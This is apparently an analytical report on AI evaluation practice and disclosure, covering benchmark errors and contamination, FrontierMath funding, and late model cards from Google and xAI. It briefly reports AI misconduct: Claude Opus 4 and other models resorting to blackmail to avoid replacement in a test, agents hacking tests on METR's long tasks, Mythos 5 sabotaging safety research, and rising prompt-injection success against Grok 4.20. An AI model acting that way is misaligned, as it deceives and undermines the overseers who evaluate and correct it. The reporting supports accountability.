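Suppose a model has a probability *p* of succeeding each time it tries a task, and the attempts are independent. It fails all of *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability that it succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time. The same model could truthfully be reported as scoring 10 or 65. Anthropic also chose its original plan because somebody could probably improve a model that passes a task one time in ten until it passed much more often.

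The formula applies to one task at a time and can mislead when people apply it to an average. A model that averages 10 per cent might succeed one time in ten on every task, or every time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. In the second case, ten attempts are no better than one. Most real results lie in between. On the complicated memory flaws, before the shortcut was removed, GPT-4 Turbo with tools scored 0.36 on one attempt. The formula predicts about 0.99 for ten attempts, but Glazunov and Brand measured 0.69. Epoch AI found a similar limit in mathematics. It ran GPT-5 on a set of hard problems 32 times and concluded that another 100 attempts would not reveal many more that the model could solve.

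The choice between the single-attempt score and the best-of-ten score depends mainly on whether the user can recognise a success. An attacker can see that a program has crashed, so nine failures matter little. An engineer can run ten versions of a piece of code and keep the fastest. A novice in a laboratory who gets ten different protocols from a model may not be able to tell which of them works, so the single-attempt score seems more accurate for this person.

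Other users need a model to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on groups of four related prompts that people find easy. The top five models scored 100 per cent when they needed to succeed on just one prompt in a group, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed on all four.

Google DeepMind gave a model a single attempt at a test of its ability to do AI research and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72, according to AI Lab Watch, though the model was no more capable than before. It is unclear whether a critic prompted the change, but it shows that a score on a dangerous-capability test means little if the company doesn't say how it calculated the score.

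### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

In the best-known dispute over a mathematics benchmark, the company got a higher score than outsiders did. This fits the company's incentives, since a high mathematics score helps to sell a model. The incentive is reversed for hacking tests, where a low score makes a model easier to release.

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard problems. Epoch kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. At first the leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25 per cent. The public also learned that day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

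In January a contractor for Epoch complained online that mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath had not known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Fortune, 2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and its permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Before the November announcement, Epoch had asked to reveal OpenAI's involvement, but it received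 permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Epoch had always been free to tell its contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but it admitted that many of them hadn't known.

The arrangement cast doubt on o3's score. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but this agreement was only verbal. Even if OpenAI kept to it, the company could have tested many versions of a model on the problems and kept whatever raised the score, which its competitors couldn't do. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or used them in this way. But when Besiroglu apologised, no outsider had yet checked the 25 per cent, because the held-out problems that the apology cited as a way to verify scores independently weren't finished.

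Epoch tested o3 after OpenAI released it in April 2025, and it scored about 10 per cent. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* that it ranked third, behind two smaller OpenAI models. According to Gülen (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer had said in December that OpenAI's high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model got a great deal of computing power for each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower score at the time, which matched Epoch's. It is therefore only partly fair to treat Epoch's result as proof that OpenAI had exaggerated, as many people did.

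Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used more powerful supporting software or more computing power, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The released version of o3 also differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December. Both scores may well have been accurate, since OpenAI's showed what it could get out of an expensive set-up and Epoch's showed what a customer could expect. OpenAI's score would be more relevant to a decision about safety, because a determined attacker may also spend heavily.

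### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to their work before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its FrontierMath pages now state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. By 2026 Epoch was also disclosing exactly how many problems and solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and had not seen the other 20 problems or their solutions.

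Epoch AI now uses this division to look for signs that OpenAI's access has inflated its scores. If an OpenAI model had learned the solutions, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on these, solving 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had seen and 10 of the 20 that it hadn't. GPT-5.4 Pro also did worse on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had, scoring 25 per cent on them and 55 per cent on the rest. On the easier tiers, it scored 52 per cent on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent on the rest. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

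These results suggest there was no outright memorisation, at least in Tier 4, but they could miss small effects. The easier tiers have only 53 held-out solutions, so the gap there would have to be about 15 percentage points to be clearly more than chance.

FrontierMath is one of the better examples of outside criticism changing how an evaluator works. Critics complained that OpenAI's funding and access had not been disclosed. Within weeks, Epoch admitted the fault, published the terms and promised to disclose such arrangements in future, and it was open about doing so in response to the criticism. But OpenAI kept its ownership and access, and Epoch said at the time that OpenAI had commissioned it to write even harder problems.

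Errors in the FrontierMath problems were a larger fault than the one critics had concentrated on in 2025, which was who could see the problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total rose after people checked the flagged problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the benchmark by correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Both of o3's disputed scores came from the uncorrected versions.

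### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, created it because the best models already scored close to the maximum on older exams. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. They had to write questions that the best models got wrong, and a question could meet that requirement either because it was hard or because its listed answer was incorrect. Reviewers could have caught incorrect answers, but the organisers did not require them to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

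In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, noticed while testing one of its own systems that some of the official chemistry and biology answers in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam looked strange. It had experts and its research software compare the answers with the published literature, and estimated that about 29 per cent were wrong or misleading, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of atoms of this element, and they expect it to be a solid rather than a gas.

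If 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 71 per cent on this part of the exam. A model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers. FutureHouse did not check the questions in other subjects, and their error rate can't be inferred with confidence from this one.

The makers responded with their own check in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that had introduced the exam. They put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18 per cent for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and argued that this was normal for tests at this level. The rate rose to 25 per cent if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they thought was close to FutureHouse's method. So the two sides differed more about how many experts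 have to object before an answer counts as wrong than about the questions themselves. "Disagreement" does seem too mild a word for the problem with the oganesson question, which is better described as an error.

FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, describes a separate clean-up in which the makers used models with web search to find questions whose answers were too easy to look up, removed them and replaced some from a reserve. In 2026 the makers issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has adopted it for its overall ranking of models, and the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test.

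FutureHouse's work clearly led to the makers' second review, because their revised paper cites it. Its influence on HLE-Diamond is harder to judge, since a test that models are starting to score highly on needs a harder or cleaner successor anyway.

### OpenAI retires its own coding test

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well models write software. A model gets a description of a real problem in a public software project, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code passes hidden tests, most of which the project's developers wrote for their fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair or impossible. It had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

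On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company became suspicious when the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

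OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the task description hadn't mentioned. One task could only be passed by a model that happened to name a new function `get_annotation`. In other tasks, the tests covered several problems but the description covered only one.

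That comes to about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, not far above the 80.9 per cent that models had already reached. The true maximum could be lower, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, or higher, since some of the faulty tasks were very difficult rather than impossible.

The second fault was contamination, meaning that the models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that appeared only in the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to find out whether they had memorized the tasks or solutions.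 All three could reproduce details of some official fixes, and Gemini could do so from a task's identification number alone.

OpenAI says it found the faults itself, in a test it had made. Outsiders had also examined the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions Epoch's own review of the benchmark. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and runs only the 484 tasks that it could get to work properly on its systems. But OpenAI could look through thousands of its own model runs and read its model's reasoning in full, and few outsiders can do either.

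OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests the industry uses, so its decision to drop one deserves some suspicion. But its evidence is good, because OpenAI published examples that anybody can compare with the public tasks and began with its own model's embarrassing behaviour.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement after finding less contamination in it. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks for faults in the tasks themselves. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

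By then the best models were passing 80.3 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3 per cent eight months earlier. They could not have scored that high if all the broken tasks had been impossible. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Models may have passed other broken tasks through memory or lucky guesses. These errors matter beyond marketing, because OpenAI also uses such results in decisions under its safety policy.

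### Mistakes by the evaluators

The organisations that check AI companies also make mistakes, beyond those in the FrontierMath problems. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, the hardest FrontierMath tier, in July 2025, technical errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked interrupted problems as wrong. It reported a score of 2 per cent with a note about the errors. That November it raised the limit on how much text a model could process on each problem tenfold, because models were reaching the limit more and more often. Two months later it corrected several models' Tier 4 scores after finding one fault in its automatic grader and another in the wording of a problem. Epoch lists these changes in a public log, so readers can work out which scores are comparable.

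METR's most widely quoted measurement is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. To estimate the time horizon, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The main criticism is that estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on the assumed steepness of the curve. These models complete most of the tasks in the set, so the crossing point lies among the very longest tasks, of which there are few, or beyond them altogether. A hypothetical model that succeeds on 80 per cent of four-hour tasks has odds of success of four to one. Those odds reach one to one at about 20 hours if each doubling of task length cuts them by 45 per cent, but at less than 12 hours if it cuts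 them by 59 per cent. A small set of long tasks may not be enough to tell these curves apart, and a headline figure of "20 hours" would not show this uncertainty.

METR has responded to the shortage of tasks and to the problem with the curve. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set, with roughly twice as many tasks that take people eight hours or more. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists a research note, published in March, on how modelling assumptions affect the results. Neither step proves that critics prompted it, since METR would have needed longer tasks anyway as models improved. The added tasks will help only until models can do most of them too.

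Another criticism is that automatically marked tasks are tidier than real work. METR's own findings partly support this. In its study of four companies' internal models, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify, but they did significantly worse when a task called for strategic judgement. A single time horizon can't reflect both results. METR also found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated, for example by hacking the test. Testers who count such runs as successes will overestimate what the model can do, and the cheating is easy to miss if nobody reads the transcripts.

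### What outsiders need to find an error

Project Zero was able to overturn Meta's score within two months because the test code was public, GPT-4 Turbo was commercially available, and a computer could check whether an attack had worked. FutureHouse didn't need a particular model to find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, since it could read the questions and check the answers against the literature.

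FrontierMath's problems were private, and 19 months passed between its announcement and the corrected version. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions during that time, but the many researchers who quoted the scores had only a few samples. One of the published samples also contained an error. Several models had correctly answered the question as Epoch worded it, but Epoch had meant to ask a different question.

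Publishing everything isn't a solution either, because public questions end up in the training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The recent audits suggest a partial solution. Epoch and OpenAI both used AI to search for faults, which makes it much cheaper for the owner of a private test to check it thoroughly without showing it to anyone. The public then has to trust the owner to run the check and report what it finds.

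The tests that companies use to decide whether a model is dangerous are the hardest for outsiders to correct, because companies often keep both the questions and the helpful-only model private. Even with RE-Bench, where METR had made the tasks and could test the model itself, a second measurement showed only that the two scores differed. METR would have needed to know exactly how Anthropic had run the test to find out why.

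## Late model reports and public rankings of disclosure

Outsiders can criticise or rerun a test only after the company has published something about it. In 2025 Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each released a leading model without a model report. Journalists, a researcher at a rival company and British parliamentarians protested, and both companies published reports weeks after releasing the models. Later that year a group of academics reported that AI companies had on average become much less open since 2024, though more than half of the drop came from scoring a different set of companies.

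### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. It had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before, voluntarily promising to assess the risks of frontier models before deploying them and to explain what part outsiders such as governments play in the assessment. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests but had not published a model card because this was an "experimental" release. TIME later pointed out that Google had made the model available to everyone who used its free service, hundreds of millions of people, only days before Doshi's statement.

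On 9 April, Fortune (2025) drew attention to the missing report. A week later Google published a short card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which put off most of the detail until the whole 2.5 series was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he suggested that Google might have released the model before finishing its tests, or might have finished them but be holding back results until every user had access. The first possibility is much worse, because unfinished tests can't inform a release decision. Doshi's statement points to the second, but nobody outside Google could check it.

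On 28 April Google expanded the model card to 17 pages and added results from specific tests. It reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report followed in late June.

PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, went out two months later, on 29 August, with about 60 signatures from members of both houses at Westminster and of the devolved legislatures. Volunteers for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. The letter called on Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model along with the dates of their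 work.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had been among the testers, and that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release. Journalists had been asking about the institute since April, and PauseAI complained in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that none of the reports published up to June had answered the question. The protest therefore got a specific fact out of Google. It probably did not affect the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were long over, and it came too late to speed up any of the reports.

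PauseAI's complaint about the testers was also stronger than its complaint about the delay. The commitments it quotes require a company to explain the role of outsiders but set no deadline for publishing results. PauseAI itself claimed an explicit violation only on government involvement, and said Google's delay violated the "spirit" of the commitments.

Other companies had done much the same. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool in February, as long as Google took to publish its first card. It published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, said the campaign had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London.

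### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. During an hour-long demonstration Musk called it "better than Ph.D. level", as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported, but xAI published no account of its safety testing, although it too had signed the Seoul commitments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and wondered whether the unpublished results would seem to call for extra safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, got no answer from xAI when she asked whether a report existed. Marks works for a competitor, but his question was a reasonable one.

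xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. TIME still wrote on 29 August that xAI had not released a safety report, so the card had either gone unnoticed or appeared later than its date suggests. The results in it justified Marks's concern. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60 per cent through the interface for developers and 71 per cent in the consumer version, while human experts scored 22. xAI described the model's biological abilities as its "area of highest concern" and said that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons. It did not say when it had switched them on, so a reader can't tell whether the public used the model without them for a time.

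| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 25 March 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Criticism in Fortune | 9 April | 17 July |
| First model report | 16 April (22 days after release) | Dated 20 August (42 days) |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | 28 April (34 days) | In the same report |
| Names of outside testers | 29 August (157 days) | Not in the report |

The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the accompanying safety policy did very little to reduce risk and suggested that xAI wasn't thinking seriously about catastrophes.

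### xAI's later reports

xAI has published a card for each major Grok model since then, and the cards have become longer and more punctual. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out in November. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) followed on 7 April 2026, when the model was already available in the company's apps. It includes human scores for six tests of biology and chemistry, where the Grok 4 card had given them for two. xAI also let outside evaluators examine an early version for deception and for weaknesses in its refusals, but it didn't name them.

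The extra numbers make the card easier to check, and some of them don't support the text. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than people on a test of genetic cloning problems, but its table gives the model 67 per cent and people 60. The card also gives Grok 4 a score of 55 per cent on the virology test, where the earlier card gave 60 or 71. The earlier scores used only the questions without images, which may explain the difference, but xAI did not mention it.

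Comparing the two cards reveals a larger problem. In August 2025 Grok 4 went along with 14 per cent of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test of whether models carry out harmful multi-step requests. Grok 4.20 went along with 30 per cent. In AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material a model reads, their success rate rose from 2 per cent to 33. The Grok 4.20 card compares the new model with Grok 4 on honesty and biology but omits Grok 4 from its table for these two tests, so someone who read only that card would not learn that either score had got worse. The card also says that safety training greatly improves the model's resistance to attack. The scores may not be comparable, since Grok 4's depended partly on protective instructions from xAI. xAI also admitted elsewhere in the card that Grok 4.20 had become easier to misuse through instructions from the businesses that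 deploy it.

The company, now trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that it came without a model card. SpaceXAI has since published at least two versions of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, and one brief news item is weak evidence that neither was ready at launch.

There is less doubt about the timing of the Grok 4.6 card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the company put the model on the European market, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Five days later SpaceXAI issued a revision that corrected the results of four tests and listed the corrections. The card is about 40 pages long, roughly five times the length of the Grok 4 card, but SpaceXAI wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to show what the model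 is useful for. About 20 pages cover coding, office work, engineering and similar abilities, and three cover biology and chemistry. SpaceXAI also named the outside firms that had run many of its commercial tests, though it had not named its safety testers in the April card.

xAI's reports came faster and contained more after the criticism of 2025. The criticism may have helped, but the law is another obvious explanation, since xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, the day before California's reporting duties took effect. The newer reports also did not satisfy the company's critics. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave three companies failing grades: xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France.

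### How the Transparency Index works

Rankings are meant to improve disclosure across a whole industry instead of one report at a time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores each company out of 100. A company earns one point for each specific item it discloses about its flagship model. In the 2025 edition, 34 items cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

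Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for six more from public documents, with the help of an AI agent. The agent found information that human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. Two researchers then scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Each company could contest its scores, correct its report or disclose more. Companies gained almost ten points on average at this stage, so a score partly measures how much effort a company puts into dealing with the index.

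The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's average of 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the 17-point fall in the average score as a decline in openness, with a brief warning that the criteria had changed. The list of companies had also changed. Four companies were new in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives their scores as 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine averaged about 49, down from about 55 in 2024. Their 2024 average was slightly below that year's overall average because the companies that later left the index had scored better. The newcomers therefore account for about 8.5 points of the fall, the departures for about 2.5, and lower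 scores at the same companies for only about 6.

Even those six points don't measure a loss of openness, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They made significant changes to 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Others became easier, such as those that require only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. The 2024 reports often included facts the companies had never published before, so a company that stops answering the researchers' questions will probably score lower even if it publishes as much as ever.

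Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for Llama 4. But scores rose sharply at IBM and at Writer, which sells AI to businesses, even though the average fell. The index is therefore better evidence of changes at particular companies than of a general decline.

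### Tests, data and computing power

A company's total score is a poor guide to how openly it reports its tests. The table shows the share of indicators that selected companies met in five areas. The last column covers safeguards built into the model.

| Company | Data acquisition | Computing power | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 80% |
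| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 44% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 33% | 22% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 26% | 40% | 32% | 37% |

Anthropic and OpenAI earned no credit in the index for disclosing the computing power behind their models, but did well on risks and safeguards. DeepSeek did almost the reverse. A reader who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon has little need to know how much electricity its training used, and would rank these companies quite differently from the index. Some information about data does matter for testing, though. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and without that nobody can tell how much of a score comes from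 memorization.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. Just four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before releasing a model and published the results when they released it. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks because high capability scores help to sell a model, while evidence of risk could help someone sue the company.

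IBM's near-perfect score is a poor guide to what the leading AI companies could disclose. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company with a small, cheap model gives away much less by describing how the model was made. The index shows that a company can publish this information without obvious harm, but not that OpenAI or Google would lose as little by doing so.

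### Do large developers aim for the middle?

The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked near the middle. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

Amazon's record fits this pattern. It scored 12 in 2023, the lowest score in the index's history, then 41 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, so it moved out of last place but then stopped improving. But the researchers also made it easier to score in 2024 by inviting companies to submit new information, and the average score rose by 21 points that year.

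The other companies fit this explanation less well. Anthropic scored highest of the five without submitting a report, so it can't have got there by managing its rank in this edition. OpenAI did submit one and scored lower. Meta lost nearly half its points and ended up one point below DeepSeek, which suggests it wasn't trying very hard to avoid a low rank. The five also look more average because the researchers added Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which all scored lower than any of them. With only five companies, many other explanations would fit too, including shared legal worries about copyright and similar reporting habits.

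The second half of the theory, that companies have little reason to lead, seems right. Sixteen of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did not submit a report, and one company said its team was too busy. The indicator on risk testing requires publication at release, so a company that publishes its test report late loses only one point in a hundred.

The index gets companies to disclose information. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those statements. Their account is good evidence that the index influences what companies publish, because the researchers asked for the information and dealt with the companies directly. They offer no comparable evidence that a company tested a model more thoroughly to raise its score.

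### CAISS reads Anthropic's report

A ranking can record that a company published its test results, but it usually can't show whether the company summarized them fairly, which takes a close reading of the report. In July 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published an analysis of Anthropic's model report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its researchers compared the report with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with reports from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

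Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software, on very large computing budgets, or on settings that customers can't use. When CAISS published its analysis, outsiders could not try to reproduce any of the results, because Anthropic had shut both models down for all users to comply with an emergency export order from the US government.

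CAISS was most critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to sabotage safety research tasks. The new model was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic included all this, but CAISS thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. The sevenfold increase is hard to judge because CAISS's summary leaves out the underlying rates, which could have risen from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent.

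CAISS found problems with reproducibility in OpenAI's and Google's reports similar to those in Anthropic's, and similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination of its training data. Google's reports therefore still left out useful information a year after the protest over Gemini 2.5 Pro, though this finding doesn't show whether they now come out on time.

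Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination. This fits the theory that companies have little reason to lead in disclosure, since Anthropic could cut back and still be ahead of its competitors.

### Does openness get punished?

CAISS could criticise the sabotage result only because Anthropic had published it. If revealing more brings companies worse press, they have a reason to reveal less. Anthropic is the company to test this on because it has twice published unusually embarrassing material.

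In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to expose him. The test measured the model's tendencies, not its capabilities. Many people were alarmed, and others accused Anthropic of staging the scene for headlines. The accusation had some merit, because Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. Claude looked uniquely sinister for a while, mainly because Anthropic had published the result. Anthropic then found that leading models from OpenAI, Google and others also frequently resorted to blackmail in such experiments, as Nolan's article on Grok 4 mentions.

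Even so, Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 disclosed the eleven-month gap in the biology filters on the company's contractor platforms. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. When Anthropic went back to them, an AI model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse, but Anthropic still concluded that other, similar gaps had become more likely.

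It also corrected its February report, which had rated the biological and chemical risk from its models as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It revised that rating to "low". Separately, it raised its current estimate of the risk from misaligned models to "low", and most press coverage led with this change.

The August report was not completely open. Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review a draft with access to internal documents, and published the review. The review described the risk report as largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for redacting the whole of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and readers would not know that this omission matters if the review had not been published.

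Companies may already face a more commercial punishment for disclosure. CAISS complained that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers its model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. CAISS worked only from documents, so it must have learned of the safeguard from something Anthropic had published. In August, SpaceXAI wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that it would "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models", and labelled Anthropic's Fable 5 "with fallback" throughout its charts. This looks like advertising at Anthropic's expense, though the promise itself does not name Anthropic.

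Anthropic's record shows that bad publicity does not always make a company publish less. It can't show how other companies respond, because Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful and gains more than most from being seen to admit problems. It also can't show what Anthropic would have published if people had reacted more calmly to the blackmail test. The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Competitors may have had no gaps in their safeguards, never looked for any, or found some and kept quiet after seeing the headlines about Anthropic.

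## Test reports required by law

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their dangerous-capability tests no later than the release of a new frontier model. If Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro today and published its test results five weeks later, California's attorney general could probably sue it. In 2025, Google defended the delay by calling the release "experimental". SB 53 does exempt a model that outsiders receive mainly to help develop or evaluate it, but that hardly describes a free service with hundreds of millions of users.

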